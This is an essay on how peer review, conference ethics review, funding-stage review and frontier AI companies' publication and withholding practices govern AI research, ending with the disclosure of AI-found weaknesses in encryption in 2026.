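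### Papers that cost little to write

Language models also increase the number of papers that need reviewing. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 2.1 million preprints in which researchers who adopted language models produced 24 to 89 per cent more papers, depending on their field and background. Reviewers could once treat sophisticated prose as a rough sign of good work, but in the same analysis, papers by users of language models had more complex prose and weaker substance. Castellacci and colleagues also report that an entirely AI-written manuscript scored high enough to be accepted at a machine-learning workshop in 2025.

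Language models sometimes cite papers that do not exist, and the rise of such references in published papers is one sign that checking has fallen behind. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. In the first seven weeks of 2026, one paper in 277 cited a non-existent paper, up from one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). This is still well under 1 per cent of papers, and the audit did not cover AI research. But anyone can look up a reference in a minute, and most journals in PubMed use peer review.

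Every major publisher has introduced rules requiring authors to disclose their use of AI, the first within months of ChatGPT's release. Castellacci and colleagues report that only 1.5 per cent of medical manuscripts disclose AI use. Readers who learn that AI helped with a manuscript rate it about a third of a point lower on a five-point scale, so authors can avoid a lower rating by not disclosing. The rules fail to constrain authors because nobody can reliably detect violations.

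Preprint servers face the same growth in submissions but have no referees. Moderators at arXiv, where AI researchers usually post their papers, screen submissions but do not review them in depth. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* that invented citations had already led arXiv to publicise sanctions. In October 2025 arXiv announced that its computer-science section would accept review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them, because moderators could no longer cope with the number submitted. Ordinary research papers can still be posted without peer review.

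A limit on how many papers each person may post can do little about the total. ICML 2026 alone had 76,159 authors. If each posted two papers a month, together they would post more than 150,000 a month, about six times as many as the conference received that year. A limit of two a month restrains only people who would otherwise post more, and co-authors may be able to take turns as the submitter. The limit may still stop a few people from flooding a server.

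Journals and conferences could get more reviews by paying for them, at least while there are qualified people left to ask. Boudreau describes a medical journal that offered $250 per review, which raised the share of invitations that led to a completed review from 42 to 50 per cent. An economics journal offered $100 for meeting a four-week deadline, which raised the share of invited reviewers who agreed by about eight percentage points. The quality of the reviews did not measurably change in either case.

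### What a noisy filter can stop

Peer review still improves what people read, even though its decisions are inconsistent. In 2021 the second NeurIPS committee accepted about 49 per cent of the papers that the first had accepted, and 15 per cent of those the first had rejected. A researcher who can read only a fraction of new papers does better to start with the accepted ones.

Stopping one particular paper is harder than maintaining a conference's average quality, which a few mistakes hardly affect. One mistake is enough to publish a dangerous method, and an author whose paper is rejected can submit it elsewhere. If each conference or journal independently rejected the paper nine times out of ten, the chance of at least one acceptance in five attempts would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. This is the formula for the unilateralist's curse, with N now standing for the number of outlets.

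Authors resubmit rejected papers, and some outlets are far less strict than others. Cortes and Lawrence found that at least 427 of the 1,264 papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other journals or conferences. In 2013 John Bohannon reported in *Science* that he had sent a fake cancer study with elementary flaws to 304 open-access journals, and 157 had accepted it. Cortes and Lawrence see some good in inconsistent reviewing, because if all reviewers made the same mistake, they would reject the same kind of paper everywhere. But inconsistency gives hazardous ideas another chance at publication as well as unfashionable ones.

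An author can also skip review. Cortes and Lawrence found another 253 of the rejected papers only as preprints or files on the web. Many AI researchers post a preprint before a conference has decided, and the decision takes months. ICML 2026 received papers in late January and announced its choices at the end of April, by which time anyone could have read a paper posted as a preprint and used its method. Frontier AI companies, which publish less than they used to, can put a method into a product without writing a paper.

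If an author has not posted a preprint, review itself spreads the dangerous information. A conference typically shows each submission to about four reviewers and the chairs above them, and ICML's looser rules also let reviewers upload it to some AI services. Everyone who sees the method could leak it. A check for danger would therefore need a small group of trusted readers and have to come before both the preprint and ordinary review, as Breit's did.

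Noise also weakens rejection as a sanction. NeurIPS authors in 2021 typically gave their papers a 70 per cent chance of acceptance, when the real rate was about 26 per cent, so many who were rejected had reason to blame bad luck. Beygelzimer and colleagues sensibly advised authors not to be too discouraged by a rejection, but this makes rejection a poor way to express disapproval of what a paper does. ICML's 497 rejections for misconduct were different, because the offenders knew which rule they had broken. Such a penalty would also affect some company researchers, since papers at top conferences have begun to count in corporate performance reviews, as Cortes and Lawrence note.

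Defenders of peer review argue that its main benefits come before and after the decision to accept or reject a paper. Authors check their work more carefully when they expect critics to read it, and some never submit their weakest papers. Reviewers' comments then improve the papers they do submit. The experiments with duplicated papers and planted errors cannot measure either effect, because they start with a finished manuscript and end with that decision.

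Some evidence supports this view. Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 duplicated papers at NeurIPS 2021 after seeing the reviews. In a survey of more than 2,000 machine-learning researchers, respondents thought that publishing the reviews of accepted papers could help deter careless AI-written submissions. There is less evidence that review improves papers. Smith describes an Australian medical journal that posted some accepted papers online for comment two months before printing them, and few changed as a result. He also observed in 1997 that nobody had compared peer review with no review at all. The experiments Boudreau surveys mostly test changes to existing review systems, so they cannot settle whether peer review is better than none.

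Even if the defenders are right about quality, authors prepare for the criticisms they expect, which are mainly about whether a result is sound, new and important, much as Polanyi described. An author whose method is all of these and also dangerous has little reason to hold it back. Deterrence also depends on authors losing something when a paper is rejected. Someone who has spent six months on a paper will want to get it right before submitting, but someone whose model drafted it overnight loses little if reviewers reject it. Requiring authors to review, as ICML does, and limiting submissions both give authors more to lose.

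## What ethics review at AI conferences has changed

Since 2020 the main AI conferences have asked authors and reviewers directly about harm, to make up for peer review's neglect of danger. One of them, ICLR, publishes every submission with its reviews, so researchers can follow rejected papers and see what the authors did about the objections.

### From impact statements to ethics reviewers

In 2018 Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed that reviewers should expect authors to discuss the harm their work might do as well as the good. NeurIPS adopted a version of the idea in 2020 by requiring every submission to include a statement of its "broader impact" on society. A forum post, *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, reproduced the new rules, which also allowed the conference to reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality. Authors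 whose work was very theoretical could write that the requirement did not apply to them.

In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and one in ten authors effectively opted out. Synonyms for "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement and synonyms for "negative" 3.6 times. This measure is crude, but it fits other researchers' closer reading of 300 statements. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. Some of that paper's authors worked mainly on analysing misuse, fairness and energy use. About 39 per cent of the accepted papers had at least one author from industry, so the requirement reached company researchers.

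In a survey by Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), the great majority of authors spent less than two hours on their statements, and just under half spent less than one. More than 75 per cent of those who had submitted a paper believed reviewers ignored the statements, and almost 90 per cent found it unclear how anyone would judge them. Ashurst and colleagues blame the incentives, since authors were neither rewarded for thoughtful statements nor penalized for careless ones. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) had listed the demand on researchers' time and the lack of a clear procedure among the challenges, though they also hoped the exercise would strengthen norms of responsible research.

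In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist and a set of ethics guidelines. It used the checklist to ask whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society. According to *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023), it also asked for the instructions given to human participants, any approval from an institutional review board, and the hourly wage. NeurIPS (2021) wanted authors to comment on personal information and bias in their data. Reviewers can check a wage or an approval much more easily than a prediction about society.

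Far fewer authors wrote impact statements once these became optional. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) reports that a search for key phrases found statements in 32.9 per cent of the papers accepted in 2021, compared with the 90 per cent who had written a genuine one the year before. In a random sample of 231 statements, 11 per cent proposed a way to reduce harm and 2 per cent described one the authors had put into practice. Others assigned responsibility to the method's users or to the subfield as a whole.

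### What a flag triggers

NeurIPS had also recruited a small group of ethics reviewers in 2020, and expanded it the following year. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, describe how it worked:

1. A technical reviewer ticks a box on the review form and names an area of concern, such as privacy or harmful applications. This is the ethics flag.
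2. An algorithm assigns two ethics reviewers to the paper. In 2021 there were 105 of them, from many disciplines.
3. The ethics reviewers post their comments, and the authors can reply.
4. The conference's chairs decide the few serious cases. They can refuse a paper or accept it on condition that the authors make specified changes.

The organisers' own reports show that they rarely refuse a paper on ethical grounds. The 2020 figures below come from *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the blog Computational Complexity that quotes the chairs. The figures for NAACL, a conference on language technology, come from its ethics committee's report and its *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*. ICLR published its own account of 2023.

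| Conference | Papers flagged | Accepted on condition of changes | Refused on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 13, all with strong technical reviews | 7 | 4 |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 265 of 9,122 | 8 | 1 |
| NAACL 2021, main track | 143 of 1,797 | 6 | 1 |
| ICLR 2023 | 190 | 5 | 0 |

The organisers intended refusals to be rare. Bengio and colleagues wanted the reviews to be "educational, not prohibitive", and in 2021 the chairs refused a single paper, only because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time. The rules confused people. Liu and colleagues write that NeurIPS could not reject a paper on ethics alone in 2020, although the chairs reported doing so four times. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) notes that people were still asking that year whether a technically sound paper could be rejected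 for ethical problems alone.

Whether a paper is flagged for ethics review depends heavily on who reviews it. In 2021, only one of a paper's reviewers raised the flag in 97 per cent of cases. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that two committees reading the same 882 papers flagged 23 and 22 of them, with only three in common. That overlap is small, but larger than the roughly 0.6 papers expected by chance.

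When two ethics reviewers read the same paper, they too disagreed about whether it had an ethical problem in 26 per cent of cases, and in about 35 per cent neither saw one. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers simply because they disliked them. In 2022, according to Luccioni and colleagues, 103 of the 419 flagged papers in the main track had no apparent ethical issue. But the organisers found papers on surveillance, and papers using datasets that their creators had withdrawn, only by searching for keywords.

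A separate ethics committee can include experts on privacy, human subjects and philosophy, but it reads only the papers that ordinary reviewers send it. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) identifies this dependence as the weak point of such committees. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* assigns flagging to action editors, who handle a paper from an early stage.

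Ethics reviewers mostly ask for more text. Of the 96 reviews that Liu and colleagues read from NeurIPS 2021, 67 per cent recommended adding material and 6 per cent recommended removing some. In about half of the reviews, the reviewer asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, and in 27 per cent the reviewer asked them to do something to reduce it. Organisers checked whether authors had followed the advice only when acceptance depended on it.

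### What authors changed after rejection

In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (September 2026), Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues asked what happened to flagged papers once the original reviewers no longer had any say. Among 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026, with 185,194 reviews, they found 2,498 papers with an ethics flag. The yearly number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn.

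Authors often change a paper's title, co-authors or scope, so matching titles was not enough to find later versions. Nishi and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an index of scholarly work, using variants of the title, the authors' surnames and distinctive terms from the abstract. They ranked the 6,618 results by similarity, read the 601 best matches alongside the original papers and confirmed 446 as later versions of the same project.

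For each of the 446 papers, they found the reviewer's concern and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They categorized a paper as "wording" if the authors had changed only its claims or its discussion of limitations and harms. Changes to procedures included those to consent, oversight, data access and release. Changes to methods included those to data, models, evaluations and experimental design.

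| What changed in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

In 76 papers, or 17 per cent, the authors had therefore changed the research itself. Some removed information that identified people, obtained consent or a review board's approval, or restricted access to their data. Others added safety evaluations or checks for leaks.

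### Concessions that lapse

To find out why so little changed, Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers, chosen to cover different outcomes. The research seemed to have changed in 11 cases. In six, the authors had already been doing what the reviewer wanted, and in eight, nothing seemed to have changed. Authors often answered ethical criticism at length and conceded part of it, but frequently left the concession out of the later version.

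Nishi and colleagues attribute this to when reviewers have power over authors. During the discussion period a reviewer can still raise or lower a score, so an author has a reason to agree. After a rejection those reviewers have no more influence, and the next conference will probably assign new ones who don't know about the promise. Unlike the companies in the repeated game described earlier, a rejected author has no later round with the same reviewers.

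The NeurIPS experiment suggests that an author who drops a promise and changes nothing has about an 87 per cent chance of avoiding a second flag, if the next committee is as likely to raise the same concern as the second NeurIPS committee was. That figure comes from only 23 papers, and some of their flags were probably mistaken.

Conditional acceptance, the contrasting case, also supports the explanation. NeurIPS accepted eight papers conditionally in 2021. The chairs could still reject them, and all eight went on to meet the chairs' conditions.

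The interviews offer less direct support. Nishi and colleagues invited 25 researchers, and three agreed to talk. One described mostly adding tables and metrics, and said reviews were "mostly to filter out papers". Another cut the part of the study that reviewers had focused on, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists and recruited 5,000 people for another round of annotation, but still called review "really about an editorial process". The third rewrote the abstract and introduction, left the methods and results almost unchanged, and compared review to a "coin flip".

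None of the three is quoted as saying that they made a promise to get a better score and then dropped it. The evidence for that comes from the review histories, and Nishi and colleagues say it happened "often" but give no count. Some authors may have made a sincere concession and forgotten it, or dropped it when the project changed direction. In most of the 25 histories, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, and in at least one case that reviewer scored the paper higher than the others did. An author in that position would sensibly spend the next few months on the technical objections.

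### How far to trust the 17 per cent

The figure may be too low because the study missed projects that authors abandoned. It traced only 446 of the 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers. If authors had dropped one in ten of the other 1,411 because of the flag, the share of research that flags changed or stopped would rise from 17 to 37 per cent. The real number is unknown, and many authors who gave up probably did so for other reasons, since most rejected papers also receive technical criticism.

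The study also leaves out the 641 flagged ICLR papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn. These include the conditional acceptances, where reviewers had the most power.

Some authors made no changes because none were needed. If 35 per cent of the flags were groundless, as both ethics reviewers judged at NeurIPS in 2021, about 290 of the 446 papers had a real problem. Even if all 76 changes to the research were made in those papers, that is only 26 per cent of them. Some of the 153 authors in the "wording" category may also have done exactly what the reviewer wanted, since two-thirds of the NeurIPS ethics reviews asked authors to add text.

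The figure may overstate the effect of flagging, because authors revise papers between conferences anyway. Nishi and colleagues did not measure how often unflagged papers were revised to add a safety evaluation or remove identifying details, so some of the 76 changes may have had nothing to do with the flag.

The labels also depend on judgement. Four researchers assigned them and met regularly to keep their standards consistent, but they do not report how often they agreed. They could judge only what authors wrote, so an author who quietly tightened access to a dataset would count as having changed nothing. All the papers come from ICLR, the only one of the three big conferences that publishes every rejected submission. Reviewing at NeurIPS and ICML works similarly, so the pattern probably holds there, though the percentages may differ.

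After these corrections, the study still shows that most authors whose flagged papers reappeared had not changed the research. It provides much less evidence about how many harmful projects ethics flags have stopped.

### Review before the work starts

Researchers have usually collected their data and run their experiments before they submit a paper to a conference. NAACL's ethics committee observes that an ethics section cannot repair data gathered by violating people's privacy. The conference's programme chairs concluded that ethics review should happen before submission wherever possible, and that a conference committee is not the best group to do it.

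Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, the pilot that Rob Reich described, reviews projects at the funding stage. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) reports on its first year. Grant applicants attach a short statement of the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain how they will reduce them. The funder first picks proposals on merit. At least two members of a faculty panel then read each selected proposal and may ask for changes or a discussion. The funder makes the final decision but releases no money until the process is complete.

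The panel reviewed 41 proposals in that year. It asked for further work on all six large grants and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every proposal, so it was no stricter than the conferences. But it could influence choices that researchers had not yet made. One team building AI tutors agreed to design its systems assuming a teacher would be in the room. For 26 of the 35 small grants, the panel raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned.

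Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* reports that 58 per cent of surveyed researchers said the review had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 37 to 77 per cent. All respondents were willing to go through the review again. In interviews, only four of 16 researchers could name something concrete they had changed, and one of these had changed the main research question. Six expected the review to shape their work later, and five thought it had changed nothing. The remaining researcher said the panel's concerns were about data collection, which was already finished.

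Four out of 16 is 25 per cent, close to the 17 per cent at ICLR, and with so few interviews the difference could easily be due to chance. The measures also differ, since the Stanford researchers described their own projects while Nishi and colleagues compared manuscripts. Some of the Stanford applicants chose the programme because of the review, and nobody recorded what they would have done without it. The case for early review therefore rests mostly on the fact that researchers can still change an experiment they have not yet run.

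Early review can also lead researchers to promise changes in wording. A team developing sensors to detect stress at work responded to the panel's concerns about surveillance partly by promising to explain its privacy protections in every paper. Nishi and colleagues would probably have counted that promise as a change in wording.

By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024) in a submission to the National Science Foundation. The panel found a risk of deliberate misuse in 61 per cent of the institute's projects. One team wanted to predict which new chemicals would be toxic, and realised from an example in the application form that someone could use the tool to design poisons. The panel reviewed the project before the tool was built, which a conference would not have done, and pressed for stronger safeguards than the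 team had first proposed. The researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and went back to the panel, which began to develop its own framework for misuse in biomedicine.

The European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme did something similar on a larger scale. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* explains that applicants completed an ethics checklist and the programme reviewed every proposal in line for funding.

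Early reviewers have to judge research before anyone knows its results, which was Polanyi's objection to steering science at all. Bernstein and colleagues planned for the panel to review each project again through its yearly report to the funder, when the results would be clearer.

### Should a flag follow the paper?

Nishi and colleagues want authors who resubmit a flagged paper to tell the new conference about the flag in confidence. Authors would name the type of concern and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer would then reassess the paper, while the ordinary reviewers would not be told about the earlier flag, scores or conference. The new conference could disagree with the old one.

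The proposal addresses the weakness they found, because an author who conceded a point would have to account for it later. Authors would also no longer escape scrutiny by happening to get a committee that misses the problem. The obvious objection is that authors would have to keep answering mistaken flags. Confidentiality and a fresh reviewer reduce that burden, and an author could end the cycle if the second reviewer's verdict replaced the first.

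Ethics reviewers are already scarce, so even a modest amount of extra work may be hard to handle. If ICLR rejects 74 per cent of its 1,100 flagged papers from 2026 and a quarter of those reappear, as in the study, other conferences would have about 200 more papers to check. At the 2021 workload of two reviewers per paper and four or five papers per reviewer, 1,100 flagged papers need about 490 ethics reviewers. NeurIPS found 396 volunteers in 2023, when it had 502 flagged papers (NeurIPS, 2023).

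Enforcement is harder, because authors would have to disclose a flag themselves, and organisers could check only if the earlier reviews were public or the conferences shared records. NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if the authors agree. Authors could also send the paper to a journal outside the scheme or post it as a preprint. The rule would work best if all the big conferences adopted it together, because researchers could not then avoid it by submitting to another conference of equal prestige.

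Even a flag that follows a paper cannot fix a failure to obtain consent. It works better for problems that authors can fix late, such as how they release a model or whether they tested it for misuse. For other problems, Nishi and colleagues suggest that conferences require a short ethics submission before the full paper, while authors can still change the experiment. That would be much more work. Stanford's panel handled about 160 proposals in its first few years, a tiny fraction of the papers that ICML now receives in a single year.

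Neither rule would affect a company team that needs no grant and never submits its paper. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could attach a similar review to something its teams compete for, such as permission to hire.

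## What frontier AI companies publish and what they withhold

A company team that never submits a paper still has to decide how much to tell the rest of the field. AI researchers used to routinely publish their papers, and often the code and trained models too. Since 2019 companies have held back more, saying that competitors could copy the work or that someone could use it to do harm. Outsiders cannot tell from the withholding alone which reason applies.

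### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit, announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage a user typed in. Worried that people would use it to produce fake news and spam in bulk, OpenAI published the smallest of four versions and withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It then released the larger versions one at a time and looked for signs of misuse in between, a practice now called staged release. Other groups were building similar models at the same time.

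| 2019 | OpenAI released | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | – |
| May | 355 million | The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, which writes and detects fake news |
| June | – | Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, decided not to publish his copy of the largest version |
| August | 774 million | Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent graduates of Brown University, published theirs |
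| September | – | Salesforce published CTRL, with 1.6 billion |
| November | 1.5 billion, the full model | – |

The closest study of these events is Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021. Shevlane treats staged release as something that works only if other researchers cooperate. Leahy had planned to publish his copy of the model but changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. Gokaslan and Cohen published theirs, arguing that many others could do the same and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text. One unpersuaded team was enough to make a copy public, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. Google had supplied free computing power for both copies, so it was subsidising the reproduction of a model that OpenAI was trying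 to hold back.

While OpenAI was withholding the full version of GPT-2, it gave researchers at Cornell and three other institutions early access to the larger versions to examine its concerns. They studied how convincing the text was and how extremists might use it. When OpenAI published the full model in November 2019, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. The delay may have helped, or the model may never have been very dangerous, and the record doesn't show which.

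### Why the norm had little footing

Most AI researchers already believed in sharing their work, which made restraint harder. Shevlane compares a researcher's code to a biologist's lab notebook, because sharing it lets others repeat the experiment. The best description of a trained model is the model itself, so refusing to share it looks like bad science. Shevlane says AI models therefore have a kind of "diplomatic immunity" when they leave the laboratory, because colleagues treat them as findings and ask whether they perform as well as claimed. But a published model is a working machine that anyone can download and adapt, unlike a paper that only describes a new explosive.

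Nobody had the authority to enforce restraint either. Under the conference system, authors cannot stop others from using their ideas and can only ask for a citation. Researchers also disagreed about whose job it was to prevent harm. Shevlane distinguishes four views of science and society:

- Scientists produce knowledge, and society benefits.
- Science is powerless, and society determines what a technology does.
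- Society is a threat to science, so researchers must manage how the public sees AI.
- Society should take part in deciding who gets access to what.

A researcher who held any of the first three views had little reason to accept outside limits on sharing. Shevlane finds that reformers had some minor successes but made slow progress overall, and met resistance from researchers and from the institutions they hoped to use. Scientific publishing gave the new rules an "insecure footing" because its founders had designed it to spread results.

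Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) was an attempt to turn pilots like GPT-2 into general practice. The Partnership is a non-profit whose members include AI companies, universities and campaign groups. It made six recommendations:

1. Researchers should report more in their papers, including their motivation, the possible consequences and the computing power they used.
2. Researchers should make it normal to discuss those consequences.
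3. Research leaders should review consequences earlier, before a paper is ready.
4. Research leaders should commend people who identify possible harm.
5. Conferences and journals should expect authors to engage with the consequences of their work.
6. Conferences and journals should set up a separate review for risk.

The Partnership had consulted widely and acknowledged a "lack of community consensus". Some researchers thought the consequences of their work were not their responsibility, and others felt responsible but did not know what to do. Biosecurity and cybersecurity researchers had already had time to develop procedures for publishing risky work, but AI had advanced too fast for its researchers to do the same.

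None of the Partnership's six recommendations carried a penalty. The large conferences acted on parts of the last two, and the NeurIPS and ICLR records already show the modest effects. The Partnership left reconciling academic and industrial publication norms for later, though this mattered most for companies that did not need conferences. It also warned that weak measures might create a false sense of security.

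OpenAI meanwhile found a way to limit access without anyone else's agreement. When it launched GPT-3 in June 2020, users could send text to the model over the internet and read its replies, but they could not download it. This let OpenAI watch for misuse, cut off offenders and charge for use. That September it licensed the underlying model exclusively to Microsoft. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, so students with free cloud credits could not replicate it as they had GPT-2. Shevlane calls this barrier the "compute moat". It did not hold back well-funded rivals for long. Less than two years after GPT-3's launch, Meta offered researchers a model of the same size.

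Selling access to models let companies be cautious and make money, which is probably why the practice lasted. Each company makes the rules, enforces them against its customers, and can change them when its interests change, so the practice does not depend on a shared norm among scientists.

### How much companies publish

Conference papers give a rough measure of how much work company researchers still submit for peer review. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from five conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of empirical papers with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has declined notably since. The number of such papers may not have fallen, because these conferences published ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014. The measure also counts a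 university paper with one company co-author the same as a paper by a company team. It leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where frontier companies announce much of their work. For example, OpenAI published the GPT-2 paper on its own website.

The papers that industry authors still publish are at least as open as academic ones. Coakley and colleagues checked papers for seven kinds of documentation, such as code, data and a description of the hardware. Academic papers did better until 2017, and papers with an industry author have done better since 2018. Over the whole period, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now submit mainly work that no longer gives them a competitive edge, so they lose little by including the code. If so, outsiders get better-documented papers but learn less about the companies' work.

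The norm of openness has become stronger among researchers who publish. In 2014, 13 per cent of empirical papers shared their code, and by 2024 the figure was 69 per cent. Conferences began introducing checklists in 2019 to encourage this, but the rise had started earlier. Documentation improved faster after a conference adopted its checklist in only 15 of 35 comparisons. Conferences seem to have been formalising a habit that researchers were already forming. A norm of withholding dangerous work has no such habit behind it, and following it means giving up credit.

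Companies can also disclose facts about a model without writing a paper. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores them out of 100 on what they reveal, including information about training data, computing power and a model's effects after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes an industry withholding key information. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14.

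The fall is partly due to changes in the index, because its researchers added new questions and scored several companies, including xAI, for the first time. IBM's score suggests that most of the information is safe to reveal, but IBM does not compete to build the most capable models, so it has fewer secrets worth keeping.

### Commercial secrecy and danger

In March 2023, OpenAI left GPT-4's size, hardware and training method out of its technical report on the model, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition. Companies seldom explain their reasons this frankly, so outsiders usually have to infer them from how a company withholds information.

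Google DeepMind's limits on publishing look commercial. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. Current and former staff told the newspaper that the company had become reluctant to release innovations that competitors could use, or results that made its Gemini models look worse than rival ones. A fixed delay suits a company protecting a commercial lead, which loses value over time, but a method that helps someone build a weapon is just as dangerous six months later. Google DeepMind still publishes hundreds of papers a year, so the embargo mainly affects what the field learns from the company and when.

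A company worried about harm should behave differently in three ways. It should tell someone who can reduce the danger, such as the maker of a flawed program. It should be willing to publish once the danger has passed. Google's security team, Project Zero, normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. The company should also accept some lost revenue, since it cannot freely sell a model while it considers the model too dangerous to release.

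Anthropic did much of this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It limited access to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, and let them use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. In June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales, although early access may also have appealed to the organisations it chose.

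### Two ways to disclose a broken code

Mythos Preview also found mathematical weaknesses in encryption methods, and Anthropic published two of them in full in July 2026. The first is an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which let a computer confirm who sent a message. HAWK's designers built it to withstand quantum computers, and it was a candidate for a US government standard. Experts had thought that breaking its smallest version would take about 2⁶⁴ steps, but the new attack takes about 2³⁸, or 67 million times fewer.

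The second attack concerns AES, the most widely used cipher. AES scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often study versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. Mythos Preview made the best known attack on a seven-round version between 200 and 800 times faster. The attack is still impractical because the attacker would have to get the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so neither publication put users at risk.

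Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and announced the result on a public mailing list when it released the papers. Any cryptographer can run the HAWK attack to see whether it works. The AES result was harder to check. The model found it in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to be confident that it was correct. They were not specialists in cryptography, and experts might have been quicker, but Anthropic expects checking to become the bottleneck in academic cryptography as models produce more results. Peer judgement works well in such a case, although it is already slower than the research.

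Anthropic ended its account by asking what researchers should do if a model finds a weakness with immediate real-world effects. It thought that academia, government and industry would have to answer together.

On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting encryption in current use. The agencies said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026), but the NSA urged operators of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

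Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so the remedy is to switch to methods that rely on different mathematics. The two companies restricted access to the findings and declined to publish how they found the weaknesses or exactly when. They now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

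The companies have a convincing reason to withhold details here, because publishing an attack before everyone else has switched to new encryption would help criminals more than defenders. They told a government that could act, and they are paying to change their own systems early. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised organisations to assume that anything relying on RSA or elliptic-curve encryption could be at risk. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) explains that these two methods protect web traffic, online banking and card payments.

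### Who could check the December findings

A few people outside the two companies know something about the findings. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the NSA briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid. Prince said that Cloudflare had also received a briefing, but that he could not give details. The two companies found weaknesses independently, which makes a mistake less likely. It also suggests that a third laboratory could repeat the work, so secrecy may protect users for only a limited time.

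These people can vouch for the discovery, but the public cannot judge whether the companies are withholding more than they need to, or how long they should withhold it. Anthropic and OpenAI write that they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but no outsider can check that without the dates of discovery. The companies may have good reason to hide the dates, which would reveal how quickly the models are improving at this work, but that information is also commercially valuable.

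The NSA, which handles the findings, also intercepts foreign communications, so a weakness that others have not repaired could be useful to it. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the government's procedure for weighing secrecy against public safety in such cases is biased. NIST (2026), the agency responsible for civilian encryption standards, issued a statement on 3 December. Soghoian thinks that NIST rather than the NSA should speak for the government, and that independent cryptographers should receive briefings they are free to discuss. He adds that volunteers and underfunded laboratories do much of the work of maintaining encryption.

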